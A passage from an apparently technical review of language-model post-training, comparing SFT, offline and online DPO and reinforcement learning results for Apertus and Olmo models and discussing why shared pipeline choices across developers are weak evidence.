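| 8B, 37 development benchmarks | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 |
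| 8B, 6 held-out benchmarks | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 51.7 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 |
| 70B, 37 development benchmarks | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 | – |
| 70B, 6 held-out benchmarks | 53.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 | – |
| 70B, AlpacaEval | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 | – |

The developers used the development benchmarks to guide their decisions and never used the held-out ones to select checkpoints. DPO raised the development averages by 5.5 and 5.9 points but the held-out averages by only 2.4 and 0.7. Some of the difference may come from tuning the recipe to the development benchmarks. But the held-out set also has no tests of chat or safety, which account for much of DPO's benefit, so its smaller gains don't prove that the development gains weren't real.

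A separate test on the 8-billion-parameter model compares several kinds of training starting from the same SFT checkpoint. Multi-IF is similar to IFEval but covers several turns of conversation.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

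Online DPO did much better than offline DPO, as the theorems on sampling during training would suggest. But the two also used different judges, which scored different things, and trained on responses from different sources. The improvement could come from training on the policy's own responses, even if sampling new ones during training made no difference.

The 70-billion-parameter model needed a different procedure because its responses became short and brittle when Xu and colleagues went straight from reinforcement learning to online DPO. They ran offline DPO first and then online DPO, which improved the model in all areas. Reinforcement learning had already cut its average response from 367 to 253 tokens, and preference tuning raised this to 495.

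Poor coverage is a plausible explanation. When a model mostly writes short responses, the judge has few full ones to choose from, whereas the offline pairs contained responses from 24 other models. If this is right, outside responses repaired a starting model that was unsuitable for on-policy tuning, through DPO instead of SFT. Unstable training could also be the cause, since the developers didn't measure how often the model wrote good long responses beforehand.

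The offline stage used β = 25 with log-probabilities averaged over tokens, which for 200-token responses is equivalent to β = 0.125 in the standard DPO loss. The online stage used β = 0.1 and started from the offline DPO checkpoint. If that checkpoint also became the reference, as is usual, the 70-billion-parameter model's reference was reset once, between the two stages.

### Why agreement among developers is weak evidence

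Almost all these pipelines begin with some form of imitation before preference tuning. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) gives the usual rationale that SFT makes useful behaviours available and preference tuning then adjusts which of them the model favours. Developers borrow from one another, so each one who follows this order should not be counted as separate evidence for it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) says that the previous Olmo models adopted practices from Tülu 3. Apertus reused prompts from Olmo 3, and both projects relied on the delta learning hypothesis when pairing responses.

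Developers' pipelines differ after that first step. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Rufus-Air* (2026) describe pipelines in which reinforcement learning on preferences follows several stages on reasoning, coding or tool use. In *Limite 1B* (2026), DPO follows distillation from a teacher model, and later stages alternate between reinforcement learning and SFT. Its developers found that SFT raised pass@k but disrupted what the model had learned through reinforcement learning, so they averaged the weights from before and after SFT. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent tasks with checkable answers. The order of stages may matter little, or other differences between the projects may hide its effect.

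New versions of a model also rarely change only one thing. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a substantial redesign of the pipeline behind Nemotron 3 Super, including distillation from several specialized teachers. A better final score could come from any of these changes or from the new base model.

The gain from a training stage depends on the stages before it, so scores reported after each stage may not show what that stage could do alone. In the released Apertus sequence, online DPO followed reinforcement learning and added only 1.5 points on Multi-IF. It added 7.4 points when applied directly to the SFT checkpoint, even with fewer responses per prompt.

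*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing five training sequences, including DPO before GRPO and GRPO before DPO. But all five begin with SFT, because the models first had to learn to answer in the required format. The Olmo 3 and Apertus comparisons described above have the same limitation. They show what DPO adds to a model after extensive SFT, but not how DPO would affect the base model or a much weaker SFT checkpoint.

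Developers also publish mainly what worked. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO and selected checkpoints by benchmark scores and informal testing, so the published scores come from the selected checkpoints. They are more open than most about failures, and report that their first attempt to update an older set of preference pairs, by having better models write and judge the responses, brought no improvement. They think the responses had become too uniformly good to provide a contrast, and results improved when they included worse ones.

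Xu and colleagues left the charter stage out of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model because it seemed to hurt the model's performance on mathematics. After the release, they found that the cause was a mismatch in tokenizer settings between that stage and the previous one. With the settings corrected, training was stable and produced a modest gain.

Open releases let outsiders run some of the missing comparisons. *Represented but misread* (2026) tracked changes through training using checkpoints from successive stages of Olmo and Apertus, and *WildTrace* (2026) repeated Olmo 3's DPO stage from the released Instruct SFT checkpoint. Running the same DPO stage from the Olmo 3 base model and from SFT checkpoints trained on progressively more data would directly test how much SFT the model needs before training on those preference pairs.
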